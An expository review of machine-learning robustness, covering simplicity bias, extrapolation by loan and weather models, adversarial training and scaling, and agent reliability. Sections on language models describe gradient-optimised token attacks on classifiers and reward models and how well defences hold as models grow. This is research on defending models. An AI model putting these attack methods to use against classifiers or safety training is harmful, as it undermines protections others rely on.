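Even when a model has enough capacity, training may not use it. Standard training methods tend to find simple functions, which researchers call simplicity bias. Researchers have often credited this bias with helping neural networks do well on new data, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make these networks fragile.

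They built datasets in which some features are simpler than others, meaning a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of them. In one dataset with 50 features, a single cut on the first feature separates the two classes perfectly. The classes alternate in five bands on each of the other 49, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one feature is enough to tell the classes apart, but a network that combined them all would be harder to fool.

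The networks used only the first feature. Scrambling the other 49 had no effect on how well they separated the classes, while scrambling the first reduced their performance to chance. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the first feature, the networks learned the banded features perfectly. The same happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

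An attacker then has to alter only one feature. If the classifier instead averaged the predictions from all 50, the attacker would have to alter many of them, and the total distance required would grow roughly as the square root of their number. Training on adversarial examples increased that distance somewhat, but the networks still did not use the banded features. In another test, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it was right only 95% of the time and the banded features would have given them 100% accuracy.

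These results support the claim that the more robust function can be the more complex one. They give much weaker support for choosing a larger model, since these networks had ample capacity and still learned a simple function. Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to expose the problem and only conjecture that it is common elsewhere.

A bias towards simplicity can also make a model more robust. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the best model minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a crude shortcut for predicting loan repayment takes 100 bits to describe and 0.05 bits per loan to correct. A sound rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.02 per loan to correct. A rule that also exploits the quirks of individual branches takes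 10,000 bits and 0.01 per loan, but will fail when a new branch opens. The shortcut needs the fewest bits in total up to 30,000 loans, the sound rule from there to 900,000, and the branch-specific rule after that. Simplicity bias would hurt a lender with 20,000 records by favouring the shortcut, but help one with 100,000 by favouring the sound rule over the branch-specific one. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched between features in the order this theory predicts.

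Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In one version, weakening the bias raised accuracy under a many-step gradient attack from 27% to 41% but lowered accuracy on a shifted set of test photographs from 92% to 90%. The right amount of simplicity seems to depend on whether the user is more worried about attackers or changes in the data.

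### The reply from defenders of simple models

The universal law applies only to models that fit noise, and defenders of simple models don't want a model that does. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers might avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. A small model doesn't need this precaution. With 31 parameters and 20,000 loan records, least squares brings the training error only about 0.16% (31/20,000) below the noise level. The law then requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.2, which is no real constraint. A large network can memorise far more, so its developers have to know the approximate noise level and stop training when the error reaches it.

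Defenders can also point to tasks with a few well-chosen inputs. Nakkiran's first construction works because each input alone is almost useless for predicting the label. If each one matched the label 90% of the time instead of 51%, it would contribute an average of 0.8 per unit of weight, more than the 0.5 that the attacker can remove. A plain sum of 100 such inputs would then be wrong under attack less than once in 70,000 cases. The first step in the proof of the universal law also fails when d is small. With three inputs, as in Rudin's rule for predicting reoffending, a smooth function can easily be near 1 for half the cases and near −1 for the rest.

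This reply works much better for loan records than for photographs or text, where accurate prediction usually depends on many weak cues rather than a few strong ones that someone could list. A model that the law does not cover can also be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression for handwritten digits had one weight per pixel and a constant, far too few parameters to memorise thousands of noisy labels, yet small changes to pixel values still made it fail.

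## How models behave outside the range of their training data

If a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it handles extreme ones, people must either predict its behaviour from its structure, as advocates of simple models hope to do, or test it on extreme inputs.

### One example, four models

Suppose the lender's past borrowers all had debt-to-income ratios of 10, 20, 30 or 40, and 92%, 90%, 86% and 77% of them repaid, respectively. The log-odds of repayment are then 2.4, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.2. The lender considers applicants with ratios up to 60 and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is 75% or above. The true log-odds follow a curve the lender doesn't know, 2.4 + 0.01D − 0.001D², where D is the ratio. On this curve, only 35% of borrowers with a ratio of 60 would repay.

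The line that best fits the four points is 2.9 − 0.04D, and a linear model extends it to any ratio.

A decision tree gives every borrower in a group the same estimate. Its last split here lies between 30 and 40, so every borrower with a ratio above that split gets 77%. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree is constant beyond its last split, so the sum is constant too. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which uses boosted trees to predict hard-drive failures, notes that the model therefore treats any later year like the last years in its training data, rather than extending a trend.

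Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and rises in a straight line from there. Three of them are enough to fit all four groups exactly:

$$z = 2.4 - 0.02\max(0,D-10) - 0.02\max(0,D-20) - 0.02\max(0,D-30)$$

Above 30, all three units are active and the log-odds fall by 0.06 for each extra point of D. A fourth unit, 0.1 max(0, D − 45), would output zero for every past borrower, so adding it would change neither the fit nor the accuracy on ordinary test data. Correcting errors on the training records wouldn't remove it, because none of those records activates it.

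| Debt-to-income ratio | True share repaying | Linear model | Tree or boosted trees | Network, three units | Network, four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 77% | 79% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 60 | 35% | 62% | 77% | 50% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 25% | 77% | 8% | 96% |
| 9,999 (placeholder) | Unknown | Almost 0% | 77% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

At a ratio of 60, every model overestimates the chance of repayment, and the tree and the four-unit network approve the loan. The placeholder 9,999 carries no information about whether a borrower will repay, yet the linear model and both networks give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

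The lender can use the form of the linear model or the tree to work out its output at any ratio, but not whether that output is right. Knowing that a network consists of ReLUs isn't enough to tell whether its estimate rises or falls outside the training range. Ordinary test data can't show this either, because the two networks give the same estimate for every past borrower.

### What theory settles about neural networks

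*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. Its experiments found that such networks extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear, but they can't follow most curved relationships.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that as an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, a ReLU classifier's score for each class eventually changes at a constant rate. The class whose score rises fastest pulls further ahead, and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities converts a large lead into a probability near 100%. The effect is limited for images because pixel values have a maximum, but a field such as income may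 not have one.

Many newer networks use smoother units, such as the GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network whose output kept growing in magnitude in both directions outside the training range. A single GELU approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, so reasoning from its shape alone might lead one to expect, wrongly in this case, that the network's output would level off in one direction.

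### AI weather models and broken records

The best-documented real case is weather forecasting, where forecasters soon learn the outcome and can compare AI with a physical simulation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, first released in August 2025) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES. HRES is a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather around the world.

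Zhang and colleagues counted a record whenever a value passed the ERA5 extreme for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica in 2020.

Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme.

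Based on the ReLU theorem, one would have expected the models' outputs to keep growing, but they were capped. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers much simpler networks, but the theorem did not predict how these models behaved.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, because the researchers chose what the training data contained. They took the training data for the AI model FourCastNet and removed every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to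 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, their threshold for Category 5.

The copies with strong storms in their training data forecast the test storms fairly well, though their forecasts were somewhat too weak. The copies without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from an already strong storm, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Yet the two groups scored about the same on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the storms. This is strong evidence that accuracy in ordinary conditions can't show how a model behaves at extremes, though it comes from one model and one kind of weather.

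Sun and colleagues also trained copies of the model without strong storms from a single ocean basin. These copies could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, and those trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the full model on three of that basin's 13 test storms. They had apparently learned from similar storms in other basins. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a real example of this kind of transfer. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead.

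### The 2026 results

Several later studies dispute the comparison with HRES. Suppose a day has a 20% chance of reaching 40°C and an 80% chance of reaching 30°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 32°C. If testers look only at days that reached 40°C, that forecast is 8°C too low, while a model that forecasts 40°C every day looks perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast something close to an average, whereas HRES is a single simulation of what might happen.

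Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and repeated the test on cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though the sample was much smaller.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each forecast into probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts. This corrects for regular errors, such as forecasting 34°C before a day of 38°C. After the conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested. But the conversion used outcomes from the same year as the test, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained. Someone using the original forecasts would not have had the benefit of this correction. In a parallel test on 2022, HRES was still ahead at short lead times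 but no longer consistently ahead overall.

The most direct answer comes from ensembles, sets of forecasts that together express uncertainty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. It also tests the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction with just six coefficients for each place and lead time. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The score includes days without a record, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

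| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but partly because it forecast too many. The AI ensembles forecast close to the number that occurred.

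The ranking of the AI and physics ensembles depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of ECMWF's forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the physics ensemble did better on records at some lead times. *Beyond the record* (2026) also found 1.9 times as many record heat months in ECMWF's starting conditions as in ERA5. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles did better, missing 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

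These results cover one variable in one year, and results for other extremes look less favourable. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, so the AI models may have learned this error from their training data.

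In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) found that several single-forecast AI models matched or beat physics models at predicting average temperature 10 to 15 days ahead. But none caught as large a share of heat extremes as ECMWF's physics model, largely because the AI forecasts were too smooth.

The models' success on record heat is compatible with their failure on unseen cyclones. A January heat record in one city may be an ordinary temperature there in July, or in another city in January, so a global model can have many comparable examples. Sun and colleagues removed comparable storms anywhere in the world from the training data. The 2026 results therefore weaken the claim that AI models forecast records worse than physics-based models do, but they don't show that AI models can extrapolate to events absent from all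 their training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out such a limitation.

### Do the remedies work?

Input limits are the easiest remedy to check because their effect can be calculated directly. Instead of referring applicants with a ratio above 40 to an officer, the lender can clip the ratio to 40, as with the earlier cap on income, and score the application. But every model would then behave like the tree and treat any ratio above 40 as if it were 40. The linear model would give an applicant with a ratio of 60 a score of 79% instead of 62%, and the lender would approve a loan that it would otherwise have refused, whereas referral would leave the decision to an officer.

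In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), the test data included a day of unusually heavy strain on the network, with values above any in the training data. The researchers clipped the inputs to the training range before prediction. Clipping should not change the predictions of boosted trees, because their splits already lie inside that range, but it can greatly change those of a linear model or a neural network.

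Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder when the range has many dimensions. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common method, which treats an input as unfamiliar if the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This fails for the placeholder 9,999 because the networks above are almost certain of their answers for it. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give low confidence far from the data, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class for "none of these" and proves that confidence in the real classes can't become arbitrarily high. For trees, *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) replaces the constant answer with one whose stated uncertainty grows with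 distance from the training data.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some failures. Sun and colleagues started some forecasts a day before the storms became stronger than any in the reduced training data. The models failed even though the inputs were still within the familiar range. Forecasters also can't decline to forecast a storm. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics models alongside AI models, which at least provides a second forecast for comparison.

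Adding simulated extremes to the training data is promising, but the evidence is indirect. The cyclone experiment showed that having strong storms in the training data makes a large difference, but it used real storms rather than simulated ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, showed that researchers can simulate plausible new storms. They slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model and produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. This does not establish whether training on such storms improves forecasts of real ones. Sun and colleagues prefer simulations from physics-based models because nobody had yet shown that generative AI could produce realistic extremes beyond those in its own training data.

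The evidence for physical constraints is weaker than their appeal suggests. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure approximately satisfy a known balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance near the storm's centre about equally whether or not its training data included strong storms, so the violation doesn't explain why only one version failed. A model can also apparently reproduce a physical relationship and still get the size of an extreme wrong. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88 in the reference data, but still made the winds too weak.

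Keeping a physical or statistical model inside the system may work better than penalising violations. The weather review cites a study of the 2023 floods in North China in which Pangu-Weather supplied the surrounding conditions for a regional physics model. This combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a conventional global model supplied the conditions, though the result comes from a single event. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) applies a similar idea to ordinary time series. Trees choose the parameters of a forecasting model, which can then predict values beyond the training range even though the trees alone can't.

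A monotonic constraint that prevents the estimate from rising with the debt-to-income ratio rules out the four-unit network. The lender can also calculate that, under this constraint, no model that fits the data exactly can give more than 77% at a ratio of 60. But the constraint doesn't determine how far the estimate should fall, so it still allows the tree's estimate of 77%, though the true figure is 35%.

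### What this means for simple models

The evidence supports the claim that a simple model's output at extremes is easier to predict, but not that it is more likely to be correct. In the loan example, which model is more accurate depends entirely on the shape of the true curve. If repayment stopped falling above a ratio of 40, the tree would be right and the linear model wrong. The weather studies don't establish whether simple models are more accurate either, because a physics simulation is itself complex. Their closest test of a simple model is the six-coefficient correction, which reduced missed records about as much as the AI ensembles did but gave worse probabilities.

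A fair comparison would adapt the cyclone experiment to models of different complexity. A lender with outcomes for ratios up to 60 could withhold every loan above 40, train a linear model, boosted trees and networks of several sizes on the rest, and repeat the training with different random seeds. It would then score each model's probabilities on all the withheld loans, not only the defaults. With 400 withheld loans near a ratio of 60, the observed repayment share would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish estimates of 50%, 62% and 77%. The lender would also run each model with the same input checks and the same allowance for referrals, as it would in practice. If the large networks didn't reduce bad approvals under those conditions, and the result held for other inputs and other lenders, lenders would have little reason to give up a model whose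 behaviour at extremes they can calculate.

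## Whether larger and more capable models withstand altered inputs better

An attacker who alters a live input often keeps it close to ordinary data, so good behaviour at extreme values doesn't protect a model from such attacks. The universal law of robustness doesn't guarantee that a larger model will be robust. Researchers have attacked image classifiers and language models of many sizes to test whether larger ones hold up better.

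### Adversarial training and its price

Most of these experiments use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the altered examples. The developer looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where L is the loss (a penalty for wrong answers) and Δ is again the set of changes the attacker can make. For a large neural network the inner maximum is too hard to find exactly. Developers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and moves the input back into Δ whenever a step leaves it.

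Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed in 2017 that adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, works but requires a large enough network. When they used it to train very small networks on handwritten digits, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they had easily learned the digits from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training raised a large network's accuracy under attack from about 4% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 87%.

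Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained in 2018 why a classifier might have to lose clean accuracy to withstand attacks. Suppose one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weaker features are together almost always right. An attacker can't change the strong feature but can shift all the weak ones to point to the wrong label. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean cases, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong and must follow the weak features in the rest. Under attack, the weak features contradict a correct strong feature in 95% of cases. The classifier can't tell these from the clean cases in which the strong feature is wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. This limit applies to every classifier, so extra capacity doesn't help.

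Nakkiran's example showed that in other tasks a more complex classifier avoids the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether larger models lose less accuracy on real data when they are made robust.

### Image classifiers

The best networks classify nearly 100% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far scale can close the gap under attack. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images:

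$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, though B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

Their best network reached 74% accuracy against a standard set of four attacks that could change each pixel by about 3% of its range, three percentage points above the previous record. The formula predicts that accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading AI chips. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. In a small trial, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some so much that the original label no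 longer fitted.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models. It tested distortions that an attacker could apply without knowing anything about the model, such as noise, geometric masks and changes of artistic style. Attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images. At these rates, going from the smallest dataset (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) would help about as much as making the model ten times larger.

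The effects of model size and training data are hard to separate, because the larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). The choice of data mattered too. The model with the lowest attack success, 10.3%, belongs to the DINOv2 family, which was trained on a curated collection of images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. The comparison included no gradient-based attacks, so it shows more about resistance to crude distortions than to a well-informed attacker.

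Adversarial training protected a model mainly against alterations like those in its training data. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a standard network on images covered by coloured masks. The network became robust to new mask patterns but not to new colours.

### More complexity without more parameters

Chang and colleagues varied complexity while keeping the size of each CLIP image network fixed. In two ResNets, they replaced the ReLUs with smoother units, which made simpler functions more likely. In a vision transformer, they rescaled the signals inside the network to make it more or less sensitive to fine detail. They trained every version on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and then attacked it.

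| Network and version | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, most complex | 96.0% | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, slightly simpler | 96.2% | 40.7% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, simplest attacked | 96.7% | 26.6% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, most complex | 97.7% | 32.5% | 90.6% |
| Vision transformer, usual setting | 98.1% | 21.7% | 92.6% |
| Vision transformer, simplest | 98.0% | 17.3% | 90.6% |

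More complex versions generally did better under PGD and the other gradient-based attacks, at a small cost in clean accuracy. Pixle, a score-based attack, rearranges pixels using only the scores the model returns. Against it, a middle level of complexity worked best for both networks in the table. On unfamiliar data, in this case wildlife photographs from new locations, making the larger ResNet-101 slightly simpler raised its score from 27.5 to 30.9 out of 100, while the vision transformer did best overall when it was slightly more complex than usual.

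A single-step gradient attack left the most complex ResNet-50 with 54% accuracy, but the basic iterative method, which repeats much the same step, left it with 88%. Repeating the step should make an attack stronger, so the iterative attack was probably working badly, and the other figures may also overstate robustness. The direction of the PGD result agrees with Madry's finding about capacity, but its size is uncertain. The extra layers of ResNet-101 did not clearly help. At the usual setting, it was less accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD (34% against 41%) and slightly more accurate under the single-step attack.

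### Language models, attackers and defenders

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned two families of language models into classifiers. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. The strongest attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to append to each text.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Qwen2.5 models that their developer had trained to refuse harmful requests became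 steadily more robust with size, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they created 200 new attacked examples and trained on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing in total, because each round took much more of it.

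Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in Madry's experiment with photographs. A likely reason is that an attack on a photograph can weaken many of the cues the classifier uses, whereas adding tokens leaves the original text intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore them without losing any of its original cues. The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy seems to depend on what the attacker can change as well as on the model.

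Attackers gained faster than defenders at every size tested. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled the computing used for defence would only double what the attacker needs. Larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that continues, defending a large enough model could eventually take less computing than attacking it, but this extrapolates from models of at most about 12 billion parameters. The comparison also covers how fast each side's computing needs grow, not their totals. A lender trains its model once, while an attacker who must optimise every application separately needs more computing for each one.

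Canale (2026) reanalysed these experiments in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using a preregistered method. For Pythia models trained to detect spam, the computing needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as N<sup>0.60</sup>, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so defending it took about 33 times as much computing. The computing used for original training grew in proportion to model size, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The other three tasks had exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though one estimate was too imprecise to classify.

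These figures may make large models look better than they are. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, and they strengthened the training attack more gradually for small models. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be useful.

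The training method mattered at least as much as size. Models trained against random tokens instead of optimised ones never got the optimised attack's success rate down to 10%, whatever their size. Large models trained against tokens added at the end of a text kept most of their protection when the tokens came slightly earlier, while small models kept less. Models of all sizes lacked reliable protection when the tokens came at the start.

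Size also seems to help less against attacks that need little computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that attacks relying on computationally intensive optimisation became much harder as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but less intensive ones still mostly succeeded. Larger reward models, which score other models' answers, are not always more robust either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that the 3-billion version was generally the most robust, while attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

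### Whether robust models are harder to understand

Advocates of simple models want to follow how a model reaches its answers, so they would object to adversarial training if it made that harder. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether it does in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. He trained copies of it on the same billion tokens, one normally and six against an attack on the numbers that represent each token. The attack typically cut the probability of the correct next token by a factor of 5.2 in the normal copy, but by a factor of only 1.4 in the most robust copy that passed his checks.

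Elimadi then measured how much of each copy was needed to reproduce one skill. After a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Both copies did so in over 99% of tests. The connections that carry out such a task form a circuit. To find out whether k connections are enough, Elimadi kept their normal signals and gave all the others the signals from a sentence with the names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

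$$F(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where Y is how strongly the model prefers the right name. The table gives the first number of connections he tried that reached each level, out of 32,491.

| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

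The normal copy needed about half of its connections to reproduce 95% of the behaviour, while the robust copy needed about 6%. The robust copy had no such advantage at lower levels, and at 70% it needed more connections than the normal copy. The result at 90% and 95% held for all four robust copies that passed the checks and for a pair trained on different text.

This is good evidence that robust models need not be harder to understand, but it comes from one small language model and one well-matched task. It doesn't show whether larger robust models are also easier to analyse, and 2,000 connections are still far too many for a loan officer to follow. Making the model robust also lowered its score on a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, from 0.67 to 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1.

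### Faults and reworded instructions

Many altered inputs arise without an attacker, as when a tool times out, a database's date format changes, or two customers phrase the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents handle such changes, using models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, made its tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats in its tools and data.

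They measured the consistency of outcomes by giving each task a score of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs in which the agent solved it, and averaging the scores over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1. One that solves each task in three runs out of five has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04. Only users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

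The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately. It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The models differed widely in their sensitivity to rewording, though most coped well with tool faults and changed formats. One possible explanation is that an agent gets an error message when a tool breaks, so it can try something else, whereas it gets no warning when it misreads an instruction. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. Robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty.

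Larger models were generally more robust and safer, and their confidence better matched their success, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. For a lender, this could mean that a more capable agent makes better decisions on average but is more likely to give the same applicant two different answers.

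The robustness scores don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, which the study excluded. It tested one agent design on each of two benchmarks, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Scores near the maximum for faults and formats may mean that the tests were too easy. The researchers also set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. The results don't cover models released after mid-2026.

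### Separating size from training

The evidence is strongest that larger models gain more protection from each adversarial training example, and that larger image models cope better with masks, noise and similar distortions. Size does not reliably protect a language model that has had no training against attacks, and it helps little against attacks that take little effort. Larger adversarially trained models cope better with attacks that differ somewhat from those in training, but no size tested held up reliably when the attack's added tokens moved to the start of the text. Size also does not reliably make agents more consistent.

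Even the positive results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The larger image models were usually trained on more data, and the smaller Pythia models had more rounds of adversarial training. Canale's proposed protocol would largely separate the two effects. It uses at least five sizes of one model family, spanning a hundredfold range and trained on the same data. Researchers apply an identical safety procedure to each size and measure how much training it takes to reach a fixed attack success rate. Each model must also keep its ordinary abilities and not refuse too many harmless requests. The test attacks should differ from those used in training. Some should use a fixed amount of computing and others an amount that grows with the model, because an attack with fixed computing may find fewer of a large model's weaknesses.

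To separate size from method, researchers could repeat the whole series with several training methods m and fit

$$\ln C = a_m+\alpha_m\ln N$$

where C is the training cost of reaching the target. If α is the same for every method, size has a similar effect whichever one the developer uses, and a better method simply lowers the cost by a constant factor. If α differs, nobody can say how much size helps without naming the method.

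Canale calculates that estimating α to within 0.1 from eight model sizes spanning a range of about 160 to one requires knowing the cost at each size to within about 19%. In the reanalysis of the spam classifiers, individual results typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. If all that variation came from random seeds, the experiment would need about ten runs for each size and method, while the existing data have two per size.

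## How much poisoned data it takes and whether model size matters

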